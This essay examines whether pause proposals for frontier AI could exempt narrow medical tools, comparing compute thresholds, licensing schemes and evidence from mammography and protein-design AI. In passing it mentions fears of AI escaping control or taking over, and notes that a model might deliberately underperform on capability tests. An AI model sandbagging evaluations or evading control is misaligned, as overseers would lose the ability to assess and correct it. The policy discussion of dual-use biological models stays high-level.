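# Can a pause on frontier AI spare narrow AI such as medical tools?

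## What a frontier pause would stop and what its proponents exempt

A frontier pause is a proposed halt to the training of new frontier models, the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its proponents fear that much more capable systems could escape human control, and want training to stop until someone knows how to build them safely. Proposals differ on how long the halt would last and what would end it. Many proponents say the halt would leave narrow AI alone, and their usual example is medical software that looks for cancer in images.

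A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, developers run data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to bring its output closer to what they want, such as the next word of a text or a radiologist's verdict on a mammogram. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion text fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Developers then usually train the model further to make it follow instructions or to adapt it to a field such as medicine. This stage is called post-training. Pause proposals deal mainly with training,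 not running the finished model.

Narrow AI means a system for one task or domain. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, contrasted software that completes Google searches with "General AI" that could replicate most or all human capabilities. Much of today's AI falls in the wide range between these two.

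The common assurance that a pause would spare medical tools depends on three premises: regulators can distinguish narrow AI from the frontier models a pause would stop, the AI that medicine needs falls on the permitted side, and any benefits lost to the pause are small compared with the risk it avoids. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. How much the assurance relies on each premise depends on what the proposals would forbid, and their wording varies more than the assurance suggests.

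### A ceiling at GPT-4

In March 2023, FLI published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. FLI wrote that this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models.

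Nine days later, FLI's staff explained the pause's scope in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that it would not ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, and that it concerned only frontier training runs by a very small pool of developers. They answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, though they did not name one.

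Neither document contains an exemption for narrow AI or for medicine as such. FLI proposed a ceiling, and everything under it, including general-purpose models, would have stayed legal. FLI also wanted developers to shift their effort to making existing systems more accurate and safe. A hospital building on GPT-4 could have carried on, and so could a company selling mammogram software. A ceiling permits more than an exemption for narrow tools alone and is simpler to administer, but it does not exempt a narrow model that exceeds it.

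PauseAI, a campaign group with volunteers in more than 15 countries, put numbers on the ceiling. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) would permit the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. Any one of three triggers is enough to make a model "more powerful than GPT-4":

- more than 10^12 parameters
- more than 10^25 FLOP in training
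- capabilities that its developers or regulators can expect to exceed GPT-4's

Below the triggers stands a note that the measure "does not target narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer".

A February 2025 revision keeps that note word for word but changes the text around it. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. It also made any model that meets a trigger "general" by definition, whereas the older text required a model to be general and also to meet a trigger. This may have been meant only to tidy the text, but it could extend the pause to large narrow models. The developer of an enormous protein model could have argued under the 2024 wording that the model was not general. The 2025 wording removes that argument for any model above 10^25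 FLOP, unless the note about narrow systems overrides the threshold, and the proposal contains no rule for that conflict.

In public the group describes its demand more loosely. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI and most future models would be legal. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the pause would cover only the largest models. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes give the group's public demand in 2026 as "a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development". These statements are consistent with the proposal on small diagnostic tools, but they leave it largely unclear whether large specialised models would be paused. A mistake there would matter more than under FLI's six-month pause, because PauseAI's has no end date. The group accepts that making the paused systems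 safe may be impossible, in which case training should never resume.

### Why PauseAI leaves "narrow" undefined

PauseAI promises to spare narrow AI but has declined to define it. It has explained why in two versions of the same page.

PauseAI wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code, but not image classifiers like those used in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* warns that if the law bans general AI and exempts narrow AI, every developer has a strong reason to stretch the word "narrow" to fit its product. PauseAI therefore kept the word out of the rule itself and relied on the three capabilities, which are harder to dispute.

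In the later version of *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong*, PauseAI argues that systems often get better at a narrow task by learning things of wider use. Its best example is language models, which developers trained to predict the next word and which had to learn a good deal about the world to do that well. Its other examples are conjectures that a very powerful image generator might produce pictures of working computer code, and that a video model might produce a film in which an AI plans a successful takeover. On this view, a model that its developer intended to be narrow may be able to do much more.

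The change of reason matters more than PauseAI acknowledges. A competent regulator could deal with dishonest labels by examining the product. That would not work for unplanned abilities, since the developer may have been honest about the model's purpose. If PauseAI is right about these abilities, its own argument implies that a rule cannot separate narrow AI from frontier AI when specialised models are sufficiently powerful.

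PauseAI offers the reassurance that virtually all narrow models fall outside the restrictions anyway, because they tend to be small. That is probably true of the cancer-image software it has in mind. But this reassurance depends on the size of present models, so it gives medical developers no grounds for exemption once their models grow.

### Approval below the ban

Under both versions of PauseAI's proposal, some models too small to be banned would still need approval. An international AI safety agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve new training runs above a certain size, "e.g. 1 billion parameters". That clause does not contain the word "general", so it could cover narrow models too. With the threshold at one billion, a scan-reading model with two billion parameters would need the agency's consent, though it would be far below the one trillion parameters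 that trigger the ban. The agency would also approve deployments after tests for dangerous capabilities, and the proposal sets no minimum size for these.

PauseAI may well have had only general models in mind, and it offers the billion only as an example. As written, though, the approval rule could still cover narrow medical models that the note on cancer diagnosis appears to leave alone. The group would also consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer chips. Developers of medical AI use the same methods and chips, so these limits would affect them even if their training runs were exempt.

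The distinction between "not banned" and "left alone" also appears throughout the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate*, a series of posts published in September 2023 on the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) took it to be common ground that nobody would withdraw current systems or forbid academic research on them. Research to make future systems safer could continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous ones. Developers could also build systems that they had reasonably shown to be low-risk, "though how that safety is shown is unclear".

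For everything else, Manheim suggested sorting future models into three classes, much as the European Union's AI Act sorts applications. Governments would ban unacceptable models, high-risk models would need approval, and developers could deploy low-risk models without it. He left negotiators and experts to decide which models belong in each class. In the meantime, he wanted countries to pass laws banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it.

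Monitoring would start at a lower threshold. Manheim wanted it for systems larger than GPT-3, GPT-4's much smaller predecessor, and also for "models in domains expected to have significant misuse or other risks". Drug design is an obvious candidate. Being specialised would not exempt such a model from monitoring, and may be the reason to monitor it.

Manheim had in mind a 2022 case in which researchers showed that MegaSyn, a model for designing therapeutic drugs, could design chemical weapons instead. FLI's staff cited what appears to be the same episode in their answers about the open letter. A reader of Manheim's post objected that a pause on cutting-edge language models would do nothing about a special-purpose model like this one, and that it was misleading to argue for the pause from such harms. Manheim replied that governments need to track computing power for both kinds of model. The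 reader had a point, especially against FLI, whose proposed six-month halt on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected a small drug-design model. Manheim's broader scheme can answer the objection because it includes rules for dangerous specialised models, but he then can no longer promise that narrow AI would be unaffected.

Manheim acknowledged that being too conservative about what is allowed has downsides, as does banning progress in areas that could deliver tremendous benefits. He replied that unrestricted development is also a choice and needs justifying like any other.

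The writer Scott Alexander summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The participants could not agree on what a pause was, whether it could work or whether it would help. But he found at least some agreement that governments would ban frontier models, such as those with more training compute than GPT-4, while smaller models and novel uses "would be fine, or else face an FDA-like regulatory agency".

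In Alexander's account, Manheim's version of an FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale) for AI would fast-track small models and trivial new applications of existing ones. But Alexander also describes the actual FDA as so expensive to satisfy that few new medicines get through, and he blames its delays for hundreds of thousands of deaths. He thinks this kind of regulation might be worth accepting if the alternative is a serious chance of AI destroying the world. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, also in the debate, were much less willing to accept the downsides of a pause. Still, a patient waiting for a medical tool would not consider it spared if it had to pass through such an agency.

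### An exception for biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, thought FLI's letter was far too weak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Given infinite freedom to write laws, he "might carve out a single exception" for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the level at which it starts "talking or planning". He would drop the exception if it complicated the ban even slightly.

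Unlike PauseAI, Yudkowsky tries to describe acceptable AI by its content, and he does not rely on purpose alone. A model that predicts protein shapes from sequences could meet all three of his conditions, but a chatbot that answers doctors' questions could not, because it learned from internet text and it talks. Software that analyzes cancer images would hardly need the exception, since the moratorium covers large training runs and such software is usually small. The exception would matter for large biological models, but he sets no condition on their possible misuse to design pathogens.

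Yudkowsky is ready to give up the exception because he expects that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On that estimate, no medical benefit could justify a weaker ban. Someone who puts the risk at a few per cent would have reason to bargain much harder for the exception.

### Silence, intent, definition and licence

For the developer of a medical tool, the form of an exemption can matter as much as its generosity.

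The least committal way to exempt narrow AI is to leave it unmentioned. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement names no protected uses. An AI tool that reads mammograms is not superintelligence, but whoever turned the statement into law would still have to decide where the prohibition begins.

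FLI's 2023 letter and PauseAI's note on cancer diagnosis state what a pause is meant to exempt. A developer could quote them, but they would count for less in a dispute with an agency that could cite a FLOP figure.

A law can itself define which AI is exempt. The Responsible AI Act of 2025, a model bill from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who create narrow AI with limited applications. Companies that qualify can proceed without asking for permission. But this approach is the most open to the stretching that PauseAI feared, because lawyers could dispute what "limited applications" means for years.

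Under a licensing system, officials decide what to exempt. MIRI has proposed this approach twice. *Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, lets an executive council make carve-outs for medical technology by a two-thirds vote, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) provides for case-by-case authorisation of specialised medical runs. With licensing, nobody has to define "narrow" in advance, and a developer is less likely to win an exemption through a misleading label. But the developer has to apply and wait, and officials can refuse.

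## Whether a compute or capability limit can separate frontier models from narrow ones

Any exemption for narrow AI needs a test that officials can apply, preferably before a training run begins. Most pause proposals use a compute threshold, a limit on training FLOP above which a run needs permission or is illegal. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, and advocates of a pause expect narrow models to fall far below the limit.

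### The limits beside the models

MIRI's proposed limits are among the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. The treaty would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop developers from upgrading existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those in other proposals, including *Keep the Future Human* (2025), in which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes requiring a license for training above 10^25 FLOP and banning it above 10^27.

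The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but it doesn't ban models above that limit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above the limit poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm to society. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

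The compute used to train biological models varies enormously. RoseTTAFold, a popular model that predicts protein shapes, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $10,000 of rented computing, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023). *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP for ProtBERT, another protein model. ESM3, which designs new proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, structure and function, comes in three sizes. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP for the small version that anyone can download and 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest. The developer's announcement, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, says the largest version was probably trained with more compute than any previous biological model.

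| Training FLOP | Limit or model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| at most 3.7 × 10^20 | RoseTTAFold (protein structures) | Moulange and colleagues |
| 2.7 × 10^21 | ESM3, small open version (protein design) | Hayes et al. |
| 6 × 10^21 | ProtBERT (proteins) | *ProtModernBERT* |
| **10^22** | **MIRI: approval and monitoring** | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.5 × 10^22 | ESM3, medium version | Hayes et al. |
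| **10^23** | **MIRI: ban on post-training** | Scher and colleagues |
| **10^24** | **MIRI: ban on training** | Scher and colleagues |
| 1.07 × 10^24 | ESM3, largest version | Hayes et al. |
| about 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (general chatbot model) | Scher and colleagues |
| **10^25** | **PauseAI: ban unless safety can be guaranteed** | PauseAI's proposal |
| **10^25** | **Aguirre: licence** | Koopmanschap and Barten |
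| **10^25** | **EU AI Act: extra duties, no ban** | Heim and Koessler |
| above 10^25 | GPT-4 and most later frontier models | MIRI |
| **10^27** | **Aguirre: ban** | Koopmanschap and Barten |

A limit of 10^25 FLOP spares every biological model in the table. Even the largest version of ESM3 used less than a ninth of that compute. But the limit also spares DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025. PauseAI would have to catch such models with its other triggers.

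The largest ESM3 model, which designs proteins, exceeds a training compute limit of 10^24 FLOP by seven per cent. DeepSeek-V3, which answers questions on almost anything, took only about three times as much compute as ESM3. A limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would happen to fall between them, but nobody could expect it to separate the next narrow model from the next general one.

Frontier models use far more training compute than today's narrow models. Heim and Koessler placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2024, with training compute growing about fourfold a year. If that pace has held, frontier runs in 2026 take between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 150 times as much as the largest ESM3. A pause on only the very largest runs could therefore spare today's narrow models quite easily. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower limit because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes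 dangerous and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improve, but that margin brings ESM3 into the ban.

### How the limit moves

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement has fallen by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a regulator who starts with a limit of 10^25 would have to divide it by three each year to keep stopping models of the same capability. The limit would fall to 10^24, just below the training compute of the largest ESM3 model, after about 2.1 years, and to 3.7 × 10^23 after three.

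MIRI's approval limit would fall in the same way, from 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in three years. The lower figure is the upper estimate of the training compute for RoseTTAFold, a 2021 model that an academic group could train for the price of a used car.

A factor of 3 a year is the low end of the published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which go up to 60. At 60, the limit would drop from 10^25 to 10^24 in less than seven months.

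Regulators might not need to lower the threshold as far as this curve falls. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall. If regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society gets better at coping with them, the limit could stay the same or even rise. Protein models are also taking less compute to train, so a laboratory content with the abilities of today's ESM3 may need less in future. That would not help a laboratory that wants a better model, and EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 solve harder design problems.

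Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can mostly detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, if nobody is trying to hide it. At 1,000 H100s, the site's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

MIRI's draft restricts research into more efficient training to reduce the need to keep lowering the compute limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. For medicine, the restriction could keep more biological models under the limit for longer, but researchers would lose some freedom to develop new methods.

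### Why not limit capabilities instead?

People who want a pause are worried about what AI can do, and training compute is only a rough guide to that. A capability threshold would address the worry directly, because officials could stop a model that can plan a cyberattack or automate AI research and still allow a protein model of the same size that can do neither.

Scher and colleagues agree that a capability limit would be better. They chose compute because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a new AI will be able to do before training. Heim and Koessler add that testing is difficult even after training, because small changes in a question's wording can change the result, a developer can choose flattering tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

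A ban that applies only after a model is trained may come too late. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, its owner can copy it, and rival states could probably never verify that every copy was gone. Regulators would then have to monitor the small clusters that can run it as well as the large ones that can train it.

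Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide what happens next. This works well for a regime like the EU's, where crossing the compute limit triggers duties, but less well for a pause, where the first filter already determines whether anyone may train the model.

Still, prediction is less of a problem for narrow models than this argument suggests. It is very hard to predict how good the next general model will be at hacking, but much easier to predict that a model trained only on protein sequences will not write phishing emails, because its training data contains no sentences. A regulator could therefore combine a compute limit with a check on the training data, much as Yudkowsky's exception for biology would. PauseAI's worry about unplanned abilities remains, but it applies much more to models trained on text or video than to models trained on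 amino acid sequences.

### What MIRI's draft would ask of a biomedical laboratory

MIRI's draft includes such a check as part of a licensing system. The system's burden on a laboratory would depend mostly on the size of the laboratory's training runs.

A laboratory needs no approval to train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, an amount sixteen H100s take about a week to perform. RoseTTAFold, ProtBERT and the open version of ESM3 all fall below this limit. Article VIII also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

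The hardware limit could still affect a laboratory that trains only small models. Under Article V, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, whatever the laboratory used them for. The university would have to move the machines or have the site declared, and the authorities would need 14 days' notice before any chips were moved again.

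Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the range of the medium ESM3, each run needs permission. Article IV sets out the procedure:

1. The laboratory's government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the treaty, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute.
2. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the training site, must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
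3. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's approved list.
4. During training, the agency can request copies of the unfinished model and order a halt if it sees worrying abilities.

Article IV sets no deadline for a decision. A hospital would also have to give agency staff supervised access to any patient records in the training data. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, and their draft requires access logs and protection against copying.

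I expect the approved list would trouble researchers more than the visits. ESM3's developers took a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, and added a layer that handles the positions of atoms in space. Under the draft, a new layer like this would have to be on the list before anyone could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method in such a run as evidence of forbidden research. A method invented for proteins might also make chatbots cheaper to train, so Article VIII could restrict it. Researchers could ask the agency for a ruling, but they might have to ask before they know whether their idea works.

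Above 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned, a laboratory depends on the carve-out in Article IV(4). The agency may authorise medical technology above that limit, under its oversight, or presume approval for medical runs in the middle range. It can decide without the two-thirds vote required in the book's version, but either the United States or China can veto. A successor to the largest ESM3 model could therefore be legal, but only with the consent of both rival governments.

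The carve-out mentions runs above the 10^24 limit but not the separate 10^23 limit on post-training, which matters to anyone adapting an existing chatbot model to medicine. Such adaptation is usually done by fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler put at around 1% of the original training compute. The largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, took up to about 14%. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval, and 14% is 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be banned. The omission is probably an oversight, and Scher and colleagues present their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

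The draft would therefore change little for a small laboratory with modest hardware. The burden would fall on the groups building the largest biological models.

### Dangerous models below the limit

A compute limit can also let dangerous narrow models through. Many biological design tools are dual-use, so a model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. Moulange and colleagues concluded in 2023 that controlling compute was unlikely to work for most biological design tools, because even the best needed far less compute than frontier language models. Academic groups and start-ups around the world build these tools and often publish them for anyone to download.

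President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a lower compute threshold for biology. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and biological models trained with more than 10^23. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order is no longer in force. Even the lower threshold was about 270 times too high to cover RoseTTAFold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover any training run that 16 H100s can finish in roughly six hours. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology, because data quality matters more there and a low threshold would cover a great many laboratories.

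The EU's rule separates biological models from general ones rather well, which some researchers consider a mistake. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is normally "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it is outside this category, and only general-purpose models can count as posing systemic risk.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the European Commission should put ESM3 in that category even though it is not a language model. The EU AI Act itself does not require a general-purpose model to handle language. One of its recitals treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general, and the small version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose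 model as a systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven stages of a biological attack easier, but they acknowledge that this assessment is subjective and not based on measurements.

Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, and conclude that it exceeds the 10^23 threshold tenfold. The table in Hayes et al. shows that this figure belongs to the largest version, which users can reach only through the company's filtered service. The open version, whose availability worries Qureshi and colleagues, took 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/37 of the threshold. Their legal point still holds, because the language criterion would exclude both versions at any size.

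The evidence on actual misuse is mixed. Before releasing the small ESM3, its developers removed some data from its training set. Hayes et al. report that this reduced its predictions about viral proteins to the level of a crude baseline but hardly changed its predictions about other proteins. However, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports signs that Evo 2, an openly available biological model, could acquire harmful capabilities despite such filtering. The study still describes Evo 2's abilities as limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes", though it does not consider the risk negligible.

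Advocates of a pause can reasonably reply that a frontier pause is mainly meant to prevent loss of control, and that a protein model poses no such risk. Scher and colleagues say that fears of misaligned AI and an AI takeover are the main motive for their proposed halt. If biological tools are dangerous in the wrong hands, they need their own rules. Moulange and colleagues suggest several, including tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on who uses a model, and screening by companies that make DNA to order.

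This reply succeeds, but it complicates the medical exemption. A laboratory would invoke Article IV(4) for the kind of large biological model that worries biosecurity researchers. Such a model might not bring superintelligence any closer but could still help someone make a pathogen. The draft lets the agency's director-general approve activities "deemed safe", but doesn't specify whether "safe" refers to the risk of superintelligence, the risk of pathogens, or both.

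## Whether useful medical AI is narrow and stays narrow

Anthony Aguirre, whose proposed limits appear in the table above, makes the fullest case that medicine can do without the most advanced general AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he assesses AI systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier. He would ban only those that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once.

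Aguirre calls the rest Tool AI, meaning AI that is "a controllable tool for human use". This category is much wider than narrow AI, and includes clever general systems that answer questions without acting on them, as well as general systems at about human level. He requires that people make the key decisions and that any autonomy come with a guarantee, by which he means a numerical probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number.

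Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He would rather equip the biologists and chemists the world already has than build "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that humanity can wait and build the more powerful systems once they are safe, whereas a catastrophe might be final.

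His claim could be true even if the usual assurance about narrow AI is false. If doctors and researchers rely on general models, a pause that spares only narrow tools will still affect them, but one that lets them keep using existing general models might not.

### Medical AI in use

The image software that pause advocates often cite has good evidence behind it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening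 found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers can mean finding more harmless ones, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, though its lower rate could be due to chance. A frontier pause would not affect this software or a similar successor.

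Protein structure prediction is nearly as safe from a pause. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from shapes found by experiment, and it compares related sequences to infer which parts of the protein touch. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) showed that in most cases its predictions were about as accurate as experimental structures. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

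Other groups have kept improving on this. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared structure predictors on 3,532 designed proteins, 391 of which bound their targets. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55 and the newer, open-source ESMFold2-Fast scored 0.62, where 1 means ranking every binder above every non-binder.

A pause would spare today's predictors, and probably the next ones too unless the compute limit were as low as MIRI's. A limited supply of data may also keep them small. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3's developers trained it on about 771 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of what Meta used for its general model Llama 3, though protein and text tokens aren't directly comparable.

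Drug developers also use narrow models to design new molecules. RFdiffusion starts from a random cloud of points and gradually turns it into a protein shape that should fit a chosen target. Separate models then choose the amino acids and discard unpromising designs. The original RFdiffusion paper reported that 19% of the designs tested against five targets worked, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

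A drug designed with AI has also done well in an early trial. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the drug, rentosertib. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. A pause would spare design models like these and their successors, except perhaps the very largest.

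Some medical AI is built on general models. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models. The assistant checks the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. It found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared afterwards.

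Under most pause proposals, Penda could keep using this assistant but couldn't upgrade it to a new frontier model, because nobody would be allowed to train one. The errors the assistant already prevents are therefore poor evidence against a pause. The Nairobi study didn't test how many more errors a better model would prevent, which is the relevant number.

### General models that design proteins

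On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general GPT-6 models could do some protein design through reasoning and ordinary computer code. Until recently, protein design looked like a job for specialised models.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The number of hits varied a lot by target, with 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) on the Japanese site oaoage.

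A second experiment tested whether the models could write sequences. The models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned parts of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. Both rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the models started from molecules that already worked.

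OpenAI also ran computer tests, including MotifBench, in which a model must design a new protein around a given fragment without distorting the fragment. 凤凰网 reports that an unreleased internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 came slightly below RFdiffusion. In predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%, according to oaoage.

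OpenAI acknowledges that its models are still worse than specialised ones at predicting a whole protein's structure, and that they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. It also acknowledges that binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must be specific, stable, active and safe. OpenAI accepts that the 10.9% hit rate is below RFdiffusion's 19%, but points out that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand and what they count as binding.

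Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried a different division of labour. Shanehsazzadeh gave two of its general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a 16,000-word guide to running a protein-design project. Claude researched each target, chose where a protein should bind, installed and ran open-source design tools, and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs and found that 354 (27%) bound their targets. The successful designs covered 14 of the 15 targets.

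At OpenAI, a general model drew the protein shapes and narrow models helped finish the designs. At Anthropic, a general model managed the narrow models that drew the shapes. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, stresses that Claude "did not suddenly learn protein physics". Claude ran tools that protein designers already use every day, including a newer version of RFdiffusion.

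Much of this evidence supports the case for a pause. The higher hit rate came from narrow tools, and the general models that ran them already exist. A protein designer could keep combining the two for years without anyone training a larger general model. Even OpenAI's experiment relied on specialised models at two important stages.

The MotifBench scores give opponents of a pause a good argument. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below a specialised model from 2023, and OpenAI's stronger internal model beat it by 16 percentage points. If laboratory tests confirm that gain, the next improvement in protein design could come from the kind of training run that a pause would stop. The laboratory experiments so far don't settle this, because they used different targets and filters.

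### Existing models and future ones

Anthropic's data roughly show how much a better general model adds when narrow tools do the designing. Working on the same 14 targets at once, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with nearly three times the computing budget per target, its hit rate was 35.1%. The set of targets was slightly different, so this comparison is rough. Still, giving an existing model more computing seems to have helped at least as much as switching models, and a pause on training would still allow the extra computing.

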